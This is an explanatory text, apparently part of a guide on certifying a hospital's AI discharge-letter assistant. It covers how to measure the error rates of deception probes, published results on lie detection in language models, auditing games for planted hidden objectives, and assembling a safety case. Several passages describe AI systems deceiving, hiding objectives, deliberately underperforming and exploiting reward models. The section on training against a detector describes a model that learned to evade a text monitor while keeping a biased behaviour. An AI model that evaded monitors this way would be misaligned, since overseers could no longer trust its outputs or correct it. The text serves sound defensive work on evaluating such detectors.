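The analogy with aviation is too lenient for the third row. TQL-4 was reasonable for a tool that removes one of several filters, but there may be no other filter for a hidden objective, particularly if Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests cannot rule one out. The extra documents that TQL-4 requires would not help much. The engineers could describe the probe completely in a page, since it only multiplies, adds and compares the result with a threshold, but they don't know whether the direction it reads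 corresponds to concealment. A certifier who borrows the scheme should therefore ask for more evidence about the probe's error rates, as well as more documentation, as the stakes rise.

One of DO-330's stricter rules does carry over well. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), above TQL-5, the tools used to develop or verify a tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. If a language model labelled the letters the engineers used to train the probe, its mistakes affect the probe, and if it also labelled the test letters, its mistakes won't show up in the test results. The hospital would need clinicians to check a sample of the labels.

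*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) examined whether engineers could qualify a proof checker instead of the software that produces the proofs. A probe gives a score without a proof to check, so the hospital has to measure how often the score is wrong.

### The parts of a tool claim

To measure that, the engineers have to write a claim about the probe as precise as the claim about the assistant. It might look like this:

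| Part | Hospital's probe |
|---|---|
| Target property | The assistant has read about a surgical error in the record and deliberately leaves it out of the letter |
| Model and layers | Release 1.0 of the assistant; activations after layer 20, averaged over the draft |
| Input domain | Discharge letters in English for patients who have had an operation |
| Miss rate | At most 5 per cent of assistants that conceal errors, at 95 per cent confidence |
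| False-alarm rate | At most 1 per cent of honest assistants, at 95 per cent confidence |
| Behaviour outside the domain | The tool returns "not assessed", and a clerk reads the letter |

The target property is the hardest part to get right. The easiest way to collect examples is to tell the assistant to leave errors out and record its activations as it does so. A probe trained on these examples may detect the instruction rather than the concealment. It would then do well on similar test letters but fail on an assistant that conceals errors without being told to. In DO-330's terms, the probe would pass verification against its written requirements but fail validation against what the hospital needs.

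Miss rates and false-alarm rates depend on a threshold. The probe gives each draft a score, and the engineers choose the score at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more concealment but also flags more honest letters. The engineers have to set the threshold before the final test, since otherwise they could pick whichever value best suited the test letters.

The engineers also have to decide what counts as one case. For an alarm on individual drafts, the natural choice is a letter. For showing that the assistant has no hidden objective, it is the model, as in the table, so one dishonest assistant is one case however many letters it writes. The engineers then need a rule for turning the scores on many letters into one verdict. They might run the probe on 1,000 letters and flag the assistant if more than a set number score high.

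The last row of the table is necessary because a probe returns a score for any activations, including those from a letter in Polish or a poem. A low score doesn't show that the text was outside the probe's domain. The engineers could record the usual range of activations on discharge letters and have the tool return no score for a draft that falls outside it. Pothon describes a similar rule in DO-330, under which a tool's requirements should identify the ways it can fail and define its response, so that it does not produce a wrong output. The range check can also fail, so the engineers should test it with letters from outside the domain.

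### How many flawed models a test needs

To find the miss rate, the engineers need assistants that they know to be dishonest. They can make some by training models to conceal errors. A model trained to have a known flaw is called a model organism. A tool's sensitivity is the share of these models that it catches, which is 1 minus the miss rate.

Suppose the probe catches all 20 of the dishonest assistants that the engineers built. The method used for the hospital's drafts gives the 95 per cent lower bound on its sensitivity, s:

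s²⁰ = 0.05, which gives s = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

A perfect score on 20 models is therefore compatible with missing one dishonest model in seven. The bound improves slowly with more models:

| Models caught | Sensitivity shown at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |
| 472 of 473 | 99% |

To support the hospital's claim of at most 5 per cent misses, the probe must be tested on 59 dishonest assistants and miss none. To show at most 1 per cent false alarms, it must also be tested on 299 honest ones and flag none. Collecting 299 honest assistants is not easy, because somebody has to know that they are honest, and with an ordinary model that is what the probe is supposed to find out.

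These figures, like those for the hospital's drafts, assume that the cases are independent, which they probably aren't if the engineers build the models in batches. Suppose the 20 assistants come from four training recipes, five from each, and the probe always succeeds or always fails on a given recipe. The test then has only four independent cases, and succeeding on all four shows a sensitivity of only 47 per cent. The engineers would learn more if each of the 20 models came from a different recipe than if they all came from the same one.

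As with planted leaks, a larger sample does not help if the planted flaws differ from natural ones. The probe could catch all 299 test models and still miss a model that became dishonest by accident and conceals errors by another mechanism. The hospital should therefore have someone other than the probe's developers build the test models, using methods the developers do not know in advance.

### False alarms when deception is rare

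Even a tool with well-established error rates can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose that one deployment in 10,000 contains deception, and that a certifier screens 10,000 deployments with a detector that has 95 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. On average it raises

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms, and
- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms.

That is about 105 false alarms for each true one. A certifier who refused every flagged system would turn away about 100 honest ones to stop a single deceptive one. The result depends heavily on how common deception is before the test:

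| Deployments with deception | False alarms per true alarm | Chance of deception after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 1 in 179 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.04 | 1 in 1,960 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 1 in 198,000 |

Nobody knows which row describes real systems, so a certifier can't read the meaning of an alarm off the detector's error rates alone.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the probe is used. If the hospital runs the probe on each draft and one letter in 10,000 conceals an error, then 40 of its 400,000 letters a year will conceal one. The probe would flag 38 of these, along with about 4,000 letters that conceal nothing. Clerks would have to reread about 11 letters a day, which is manageable. A false alarm about the whole assistant would do much more harm, because it might start an investigation lasting weeks or end the project.

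At the ELISA Project workshop, Nicola Di Miscio recommended tuning AI reviewers to miss as little as possible, even if they raise more false alarms: "better an annoying alert than an invisible defect." This is sensible as long as people keep reading the alerts. After a hundred false ones, a clerk may dismiss the next without looking and miss a real defect. The hospital should therefore measure the sensitivity of the probe and the clerks together, for example by planting letters with concealed errors among the real ones.

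For half of its alarms to be true when deception occurs in one deployment in 10,000, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500. Showing such a rate at 95 per cent confidence takes about 31,500 honest cases without a false alarm. Testers could collect that many letters but not that many models. A follow-up test can help if it fails for different reasons. If it also raises false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases, independently of the probe, both will raise a false alarm in only 1 in 10,000 honest cases.

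When the probe finds nothing, the same arithmetic limits how much reassurance it can give. By Bayes' rule, a result without an alarm divides the odds of deception by

(1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ miss rate = 0.99 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 20.

If the engineers have shown only 86 per cent sensitivity, by catching 20 of 20 test cases, they can rely on a negative result to lower the odds that the assistant conceals errors by a factor of only about 7. Somebody who put the chance at 1 in 100 before the test should still put it at about 1 in 700 afterwards. The result is useful alongside other evidence but is a weak replacement for it, especially if discovering the deception late would be catastrophic.

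### What coverage of a network's internals could mean

Error rates measure how well a tool does on known examples. A certifier will also want to know how much of the network the tool examined, which researchers could express as at least three different percentages.

One is the share of the activations that a tool reconstructs. For a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector h as Dz, a common measure is

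1 − (average of ‖h − Dz‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 99 per cent sounds reassuring. But suppose that 99 per cent of the variation in the activations concerns grammar and medical vocabulary and 1 per cent concerns whether to conceal an error. The autoencoder could reproduce the grammar and vocabulary perfectly, lose everything about concealment, and still score 99 per cent.

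Another is the share of behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Researchers replace the activations with the explained version and measure how much of the model's performance survives. If L is the original model's average prediction error, Lₑ the error with the explained version, and L₀ the error with that part of the network disabled, the share is

(L₀ − Lₑ) ÷ (L₀ − L).

With L = 2, Lₑ = 2.4 and L₀ = 10, this comes to 95 per cent. The figure depends on how the researchers disable the part. If they set the activations to their average instead of zero, L₀ might be only 4, and the same explanation would account for 80 per cent. Rare behaviour also has little effect on the score, because the score is averaged over all tokens. If letters have 400 tokens and one letter in 100,000 contains a leaked name of three tokens, leaked names make up 3 tokens in 40 million. An explanation that left out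 the whole mechanism behind the leak would score almost as high as one that included it.

The remaining candidate is sensitivity, the share of known flaws that a tool finds. It is the closest of the three to what a certifier wants to know, but it covers only flaws that somebody thought to plant. It can also be high when the other two are close to zero. For example, a probe that reads a single direction in a space that may have thousands of dimensions might catch all 20 dishonest assistants while explaining hardly any of the activations or behaviour. None of the three percentages can therefore stand in for another, and "the audit covered 95 per cent of the model" has no clear meaning unless the auditor specifies what was measured.

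The position paper *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) includes coverage in its proposed requirements for audits. Domain experts would define the safety properties, and technical auditors would find and validate the circuits involved. The auditors would then translate their explanations into the experts' concepts, with an estimate of coverage, and verify that any correction lasts and has no harmful side effects. The paper concludes that current methods fail both to find circuits automatically in large models and to translate them faithfully into domain concepts with an estimate of coverage.

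At the hospital, such a translation might turn a diagram of attention heads into the sentence "the assistant copies names from the section of the record headed Patient". Clinicians could understand this and compare it with how they think a letter should be written. The auditors might add that the explanation accounts for the names in 900 of 1,000 test drafts. This is more useful than a percentage of activations, because a clinician can ask what happened in the other 100. If the assistant took some of those names from a field for relatives, a second patient's name could enter a letter the same way.

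Measuring an explanation's coverage of a concept the certifier cares about is probably the right approach, but the estimate still cannot show that a harmful mechanism is absent. An explanation that covers 99.9 per cent of the names in drafts leaves 1 in 1,000 unexplained, whereas the hospital's claim is that fewer than 1 in 100,000 letters contain a leak. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open question in the field whether it is possible to verify that specific harmful mechanisms are absent.

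## Examine how existing interpretability tools have performed

The hospital wants a probe that misses at most 5 per cent of the assistants that conceal errors and flags at most 1 per cent of the honest ones. Some probes have come close to these figures in published tests, but similar probes have failed badly in other tests. Researchers also often can't be sure that the lies they test on are real lies. Sparse autoencoders and circuits have a weaker record and are mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

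### The deception probe behind the best-known figures

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They told Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and recorded its activations on the same factual statements under both instructions. One statement began "The blue whale is the". They then trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish the two instructions from these activations. They cut off the end of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply learn to recognise false statements.

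They then tried the probe on more realistic scenarios. In one, a model that has traded shares on inside information has to report to its manager. Seth and Sankarapu give the AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999 and say the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

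An alarm also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed for one at which the probe would flag 1 per cent of answers to ordinary requests. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the work and found that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the answers, although the method called for one average score per answer. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught in a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The problem would not have shown up in the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

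A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on ordinary requests is also easier to achieve than the hospital's target, because an honest letter about a surgical error is much more like a dishonest one than a recipe is.

### New kinds of lie

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 in a game where the prompt told the model to lie, 0.518 when the model deliberately did badly on a test, and 0.374 when a prompt pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. In that last case, honest answers usually scored higher than lies.

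Probes trained and tested on the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive answers, although these probes may also pick up cues specific to their set. Detecting kinds of lies that were absent from their training data is harder. The pair of instructions used for training explained about 71 per cent of the variation among 2,000 probes, more than any other factor. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because nobody can choose that way in practice.

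Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kind of deception it is worried about and train a probe for that. This suits the hospital because its concern is specific. But even with an AUROC of 0.797, the probe would rate an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about one time in five.

Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest answers from four open-weight models, includes a harder case in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe has an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies for Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained the same way on a deeper layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at a threshold set on ordinary requests.

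Their analysis shows how easily wording can mislead a tester. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowing the answer scores 0.916 without reading any activations. They therefore also compared replies with identical text, "I do not know the answer", which was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. On these replies, directions derived from role-play by deceptive and honest characters did no better than random directions on two of the four models. Another direction, derived by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third.

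The hospital should copy this test and compare letters that use the same words but differ in what the assistant knows. Its letters contain many phrases such as "no sign of infection", and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that linear probes often fail when a statement changes from affirmative to negative. Al Zami and colleagues evaluated six detectors, using thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of the honest answers in each set. None of the detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

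### Whether the lies in the tests are real

These scores are only as reliable as the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve a goal.

A model may say something false by mistake or out of habit rather than to deceive. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may do so without aiming to mislead her. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen was arguably sincere.

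Tests that instruct a model to lie have a different problem, because the model may be playing a role rather than trying to deceive anyone. One widely used test casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer read like fiction, describing its posture and steady voice. When asked whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all but one of the Google models tested rated most of them much less plausible than prompts from real users. The insider trading scenario has the same weakness, because its prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. A probe that detects acting could do well on these tests but miss a model that lies to achieve its own goal.

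Smith and colleagues examine five ways around the problem and consider each of them useful but insufficient on its own:

| Remedy | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention | Somebody still has to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Lies that the model does not spell out would count as honest |
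| Train a belief or a habit of lying into a model | The training may produce a reflex, and testers must check the belief as they would in any other model |
| Study deception in realistic use | There are even more possible explanations for what the model did |
| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalises | Nobody can test whether it has, without genuine examples |

Some of the benchmark labels are also wrong. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the labels in the part of Liars' Bench where a model gives wrong answers to dangerous questions. The checking model disagreed with 34 per cent of the labels on supposed lies and 13 per cent of those on honest answers. The checking model can be wrong too, but if a third of the supposed lies were honest, a perfect probe would appear to miss a third of the lies. Poor results therefore need as much scrutiny as good ones.

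### Lies that researchers trained into models

To get more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", so the belief affects its answers even when nobody asks about it. To check that a model held its belief, they discarded any answer whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of it. On new tasks where gender mattered, models built from the older Qwen model acted on the belief 60 per cent of the time, and those built from the newer one did so 78 per cent of the time.

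The study compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Detector | What it uses | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | Activations averaged over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations at the yes or no that answers this question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
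| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge | A second language model that reads the reasoning and the answer | 0.95 | 0.82 |

If the 2025 probe still passes 99 per cent of honest answers, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it catches only about 5 per cent of lies. Its AUROC of 0.75 on the same models shows that its scores partly separate lies from honest answers, but the threshold is in the wrong place. The judge leads partly because the researchers selected examples whose reasoning reveals the lie.

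The two probes fail for different reasons. The 2025 probe was still at chance when a prompt, rather than training, gave a model the secret about gender, so it seems unable to detect this type of lie in either case. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, and its score dropped only after training. A hospital that tested such a probe on an assistant instructed to conceal errors could therefore greatly overestimate how well the probe works on an assistant that learned to conceal them.

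Later in 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported much better results. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of situations and trained larger probes, which read six layers and many tokens at once. The researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", which removes the part of the score that comes from the topic. In one test, two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying, and their transcripts have the same structure once the reasoning is removed. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.995, detected 94 per cent of the lies and flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. The paper also reports success in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed.

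This is the strongest evidence so far that a probe can detect something the text does not reveal, but it still falls slightly short of the hospital's claim. A comparison of two models provides little evidence of how often the probe would fail on a third, however many transcripts it includes. Most of the training data are artificial, and only 5.5 per cent of the transcripts contain reasoning.

The probe also covers less than the hospital needs. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false and leave out true statements that mislead. A letter that omits a surgical error may contain no false sentences. To turn the omission into a statement the probe can check, the hospital could ask the assistant afterwards whether the letter mentions every complication in the record, and run the probe on the reply. The hospital would have to measure the error rates of this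 method itself.

### Probes in production

Developers already run probes in commercial products to catch misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Ground truth is easier to establish here than for deception, because an expert can read a request and judge what the user is asking for.

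Kramár and colleagues had the most difficulty with long inputs. Suppose a dangerous passage has ten tokens that each score 5, and the rest of the prompt scores 0. The average score is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.005 in one of 10,000, so a probe that averages scores will miss the passage in the longer prompt. They therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. Training on long inputs also helps, but it costs more than ten times as much for similar results. The hospital has the same problem if it tests a probe on short records and then uses it on patients with decades of notes.

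Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, on the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and passes the 8 per cent of cases in between to the language model. It did better than either alone, although the error bars were wide. The new designs did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

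Numerical differences between training and deployment seem to be a minor problem for probes. The computers that serve a model group requests in varying batches and may round numbers differently from the computers used to train the probe. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found the resulting noise harmless to probes that read the prompt.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to deny doing so. Four teams investigated without knowing what to look for. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed.

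Seth and Sankarapu cite the game in support of interpretability because the teams with interpretability tools outperformed the team without access to the data. But those teams also had the data, and a team can find a planted objective by searching the training documents for it. The game therefore shows that deep access helps, but not how much of the help came from interpretability. A fairer test would give two teams the same documents and the same opportunity to question the model, but give only one of them the tools.

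In later work, access to a model's internals seems to add little. AuditBench (2026) includes models trained in several ways to have hidden behaviours, 14 in all, and to refuse to confess them. An automated agent investigates these models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that it gained no measurable benefit from methods that use the models' internals. Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition, had a separate track for entrants with access to the internals. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winning method on its held-out data scores the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Their combination of two directions would have come 16th out of 30, behind an ordinary trained probe.

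Questioning a model directly is not a reliable baseline either. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B 22 questions about its goals and training, and it falsely admitted to several things, including a hidden objective. A version trained to exploit reward models denied that training but claimed a secret objective to take over the world. Llama also confessed to four of AuditBench's behaviours, which nobody had trained into it, in response to 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. For two newer Qwen models, the figure was at most 2.5 per cent.

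It is largely unknown whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believe their supposed lies are false. The developers of one set, built to underperform in tests, wrote that their models probably do not think of themselves as underperforming. The Anthropic model is a better case because it also exploited reward-model errors that its developers had kept out of its training. Cooney and colleagues' own models learned from examples produced under a prompt, so they may resemble models that lie on instruction. A deployed model, however, could learn to lie at any stage of training.

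This affects how we interpret failures as well as successes, because a perfect lie detector should find nothing in a model organism that only has a reflex. It may not matter to the hospital whether the assistant believes anything, as long as the tool finds assistants that leave out errors. But the hospital would then have to describe the tool as a detector of omissions rather than deception.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

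Sparse autoencoders, which were meant to produce a readable list of the concepts inside a model, have mostly performed worse than simpler tools in direct comparisons. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which the autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and others in which they did worse than random baselines or gave fragile results when researchers used their features to steer a model. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a similar finding for deception, where researchers had used software to label the features.

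AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it, using two Gemma 2 models. One of the best detection methods used the difference between the model's average activations with and without the concept. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

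These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because they start from a concept already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels, so it might show an auditor something nobody had thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools the successful teams used in the Anthropic game. If an unexpected feature gives an auditor an idea for a request to test, the test will show whether the idea was useful.

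### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a behaviour has only one correct explanation, as a certifier might expect, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A program could calculate this as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which give the same answers by different steps.

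The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers found 85 circuits inside it that each computed the function perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps in an average of 535.8 different ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also tried the reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved as the algorithms predicted when they intervened on the activations. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 places altogether.

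The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one. The researchers could not search all of a larger network trained to recognise handwritten digits, but they found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

These are all toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but they want a reason to think it would disappear. They also note that having several explanations can be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control what the network does. A formal proof that a circuit agrees with the network would not single out one of the 85 circuits, since they all give the right answers.

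The problem is more serious when somebody claims to have removed a mechanism. Suppose the hospital's engineers find a circuit that copies names from the field for relatives, and disable it. If another circuit can also copy them, the leaks may continue. The engineers should test the changed assistant as they would a new version, and not describe the circuit as the only way names can leak.

### Detecting a fault and correcting it

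A model can also contain the right information and fail to act on it. The 2026 clinical study by Basu and colleagues found a 53-point gap between detecting hazards internally and dealing with them in the answer. A probe is useful as an alarm in such cases because it can catch hazards that the answer misses. The obvious way to correct the answer is to push the activations towards "hazard present", but a direction that predicts a hazard may not be one that the model uses to write its answer. Some directions do influence behaviour. In a small test, Al Zami and colleagues steered a model with one of their role-play directions, and it disclosed a hidden fact less often. This was a change for the worse, and it doesn't show that the same method can make a model more open.

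Automatic correction can also introduce errors into good answers. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 letters omit a hazard, and steering repairs 30 of these but introduces an error into 1 per cent of the other 9,900, or 99 letters. The hospital could instead use the probe only to pick letters for a clerk to reread. With 95 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the probe would select 194 letters, including 95 of the 100 bad ones, which the clerk could correct without steering. An engineer who wants credit for automatic correction therefore needs separate evidence of how many errors it repairs and how many it causes.

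### Training against a detector

A model that developers penalise for setting off a detector may learn to evade it, because training rewards better behaviour and better concealment equally. Smith and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The data rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor that read the text penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which preserved the bias without setting off the monitor. Models could also learn to evade probes, because training can change the activations that probes read. Training pressure can also degrade written reasoning, and Hollinsworth and colleagues mention numerous cases in which developers applied such pressure by accident. Cooney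 and colleagues tested detectors only on model organisms that had not been trained to evade them.

Selection can have a similar effect even if the probe never enters the training program. Suppose a probe misses 5 per cent of dishonest assistants, and a developer builds 20 versions that are all dishonest, discarding each one the probe flags. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

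1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

The developer may have acted in good faith, but the surviving version's clean result is very weak evidence. The hospital should ask how often the developer used the probe and how many versions it rejected. It should also keep a different detector for the final assessment, preferably one the developer has never seen. A second probe trained on the same data would be a poor choice, because an assistant that learned to evade the first might also evade the second.

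### Tool claims that the evidence supports

Of the three uses of a probe in the previous section, the evidence is good for suggesting tests, mixed for raising an alarm and poor for replacing other evidence. A certifier could treat specific claims as follows:

| Claim about a tool | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|
| It suggests requests worth testing | Good enough for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits, because the tests check every suggestion |
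| It flags dangerous requests that an expert could recognise | Good for probes, if the tests cover long inputs and the threshold in use, but weak against attackers who adapt |
| It flags statements that the model believes to be false | Promising for the newest probes, but each model and type of lie needs its own test |
| It identifies the only mechanism behind a behaviour | None |
| It corrects the faults that it detects | None without separate tests of the correction |
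| It shows that a model has no hidden objective | None |

The hospital can therefore add a deception probe to its other checks, but it should not drop any of them when the probe finds nothing. To make a stronger claim, it would need probe results from dozens of independently built assistants, honest and dishonest, that write the same letters. Some of the dishonest ones should come from a team that trained them to evade the probe.

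## Combine the evidence into a safety case and look for what would defeat it

No single piece of the hospital's evidence can settle its claim, because each result rests on assumptions that it cannot confirm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It brings the separate results together and sets out the assumptions behind each one. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and the armed forces have since used it too.

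### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. An argument explains why a claim follows from narrower claims, and evidence supports the narrowest ones. Each step also needs a side-claim explaining why it is valid. For example, "the assistant leaked nothing in 300,000 sampled drafts" supports "the assistant will rarely leak in service" only with the side-claim that the sampled drafts resemble the letters clinicians will request.

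A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. An example is "The sample contains only weekday letters, and temporary staff request most of the weekend ones", which somebody can check. "AI is unpredictable" is not a defeater because it is too vague to investigate.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a method called Assurance 2.0 in 2021. It examines a case from three sides, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe as follows:

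1. The positive view asks whether the top claim would follow if everything beneath it were true, and whether each step and each piece of evidence is good enough to accept.
2. The negative view is a deliberate search for defeaters.
3. The residual-doubt view records the doubts that remain and asks whether the case still deserves enough confidence.

Looking for what would defeat a safety case matters because the people who write it naturally look for support. To correct for this, a reviewer can write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough.

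Once someone has found the weekend defeater, the hospital can test more weekend letters, exclude them from the operating domain, or accept the doubt and say so. If it accepts the doubt, somebody has to estimate the risk and take responsibility for it. Feakins and colleagues describe the British rule for such decisions, that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible may stop reducing the risk only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

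### A short case for the hospital's assistant

Suppose the hospital adds the filter that checks every name and number in a draft, and a probe that looks for signs that the assistant is using another patient's information. Clerks reread the drafts that the probe flags. Both run before the clinician sees the draft, so they are part of the system that the hospital wants to certify. The case could look like this:

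- **Top claim:** fewer than 1 in 100,000 drafts that reach a clinician contain another patient's identifier.
  - **Claim 1:** the leak rate is below this threshold in ordinary use. Evidence: sampled letters.
  - **Claim 2:** records that are rare in the sample do not have a much higher rate. Evidence: bounds on selected prompts.
  - **Claim 3:** when the model does produce another patient's identifier, the system usually stops it. Evidence: tests of the filter and the probe.

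Claim 1 would be enough if all its assumptions held. Claims 2 and 3 provide some protection if they do not.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 357,000 sampled drafts with no leak found, which allows for leaks the oracle misses | A rate below 1 in 100,000 for similar requests | Future requests resemble the sample, drafts are nearly independent, and the oracle finds real leaks as often as planted ones | A kind of leak that the oracle cannot see, or a new department with different letters |
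| Bounds on short items, such as the name of a clinic, for selected records that include twins | A limit on the probability of a leak in those items, counting every possible answer | The live system uses the same prompts and gives the same token probabilities | A leak in the free text, or a change to the prompt |
| The filter on outgoing text | Hospital numbers and most surnames from outside the patient's record cannot get through | The list of permitted names is right, and every draft passes through the filter | A document about somebody else in the patient's record |
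| The internal probe | Clerks catch some leaks that the filter misses, such as the surname Baker | Planted leaks resemble real ones, and clerks keep reading the flagged drafts carefully | Real leaks with low scores, or new model weights |

A misfiled document could defeat most of this evidence at once. If somebody puts a letter about a neighbour into a patient's record, the filter adds the neighbour's name to its permitted list. The assistant may be unable to tell that the letter concerns someone else, so the probe's score could stay low. A clerk who checks a suspicious name against the record may accept it too. The oracle would then also miss the leak, and the sampled drafts would look clean.

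The hospital could check a random sample of records to find out how much this matters. If 1 letter in 50,000 draws on a record containing a misfiled document, and the assistant copies the wrong name half the time, misfiling alone would cause 1 leak in 100,000 letters, which is the entire allowance. The hospital would then need to improve its filing, because work on the model could not substitute for that.

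### Why partial results cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose that the filter and the probe each miss 1 per cent of leaks. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 1 leak in 10,000 gets past both. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(probe misses, given that the filter has missed).

The second factor is 1 per cent only if the misses are independent. If the probe also misses half of the leaks that the filter misses, the result is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times worse. Misfiled documents could easily cause this, because they would have to account for only 1 leak in 200 if both checks always missed them.

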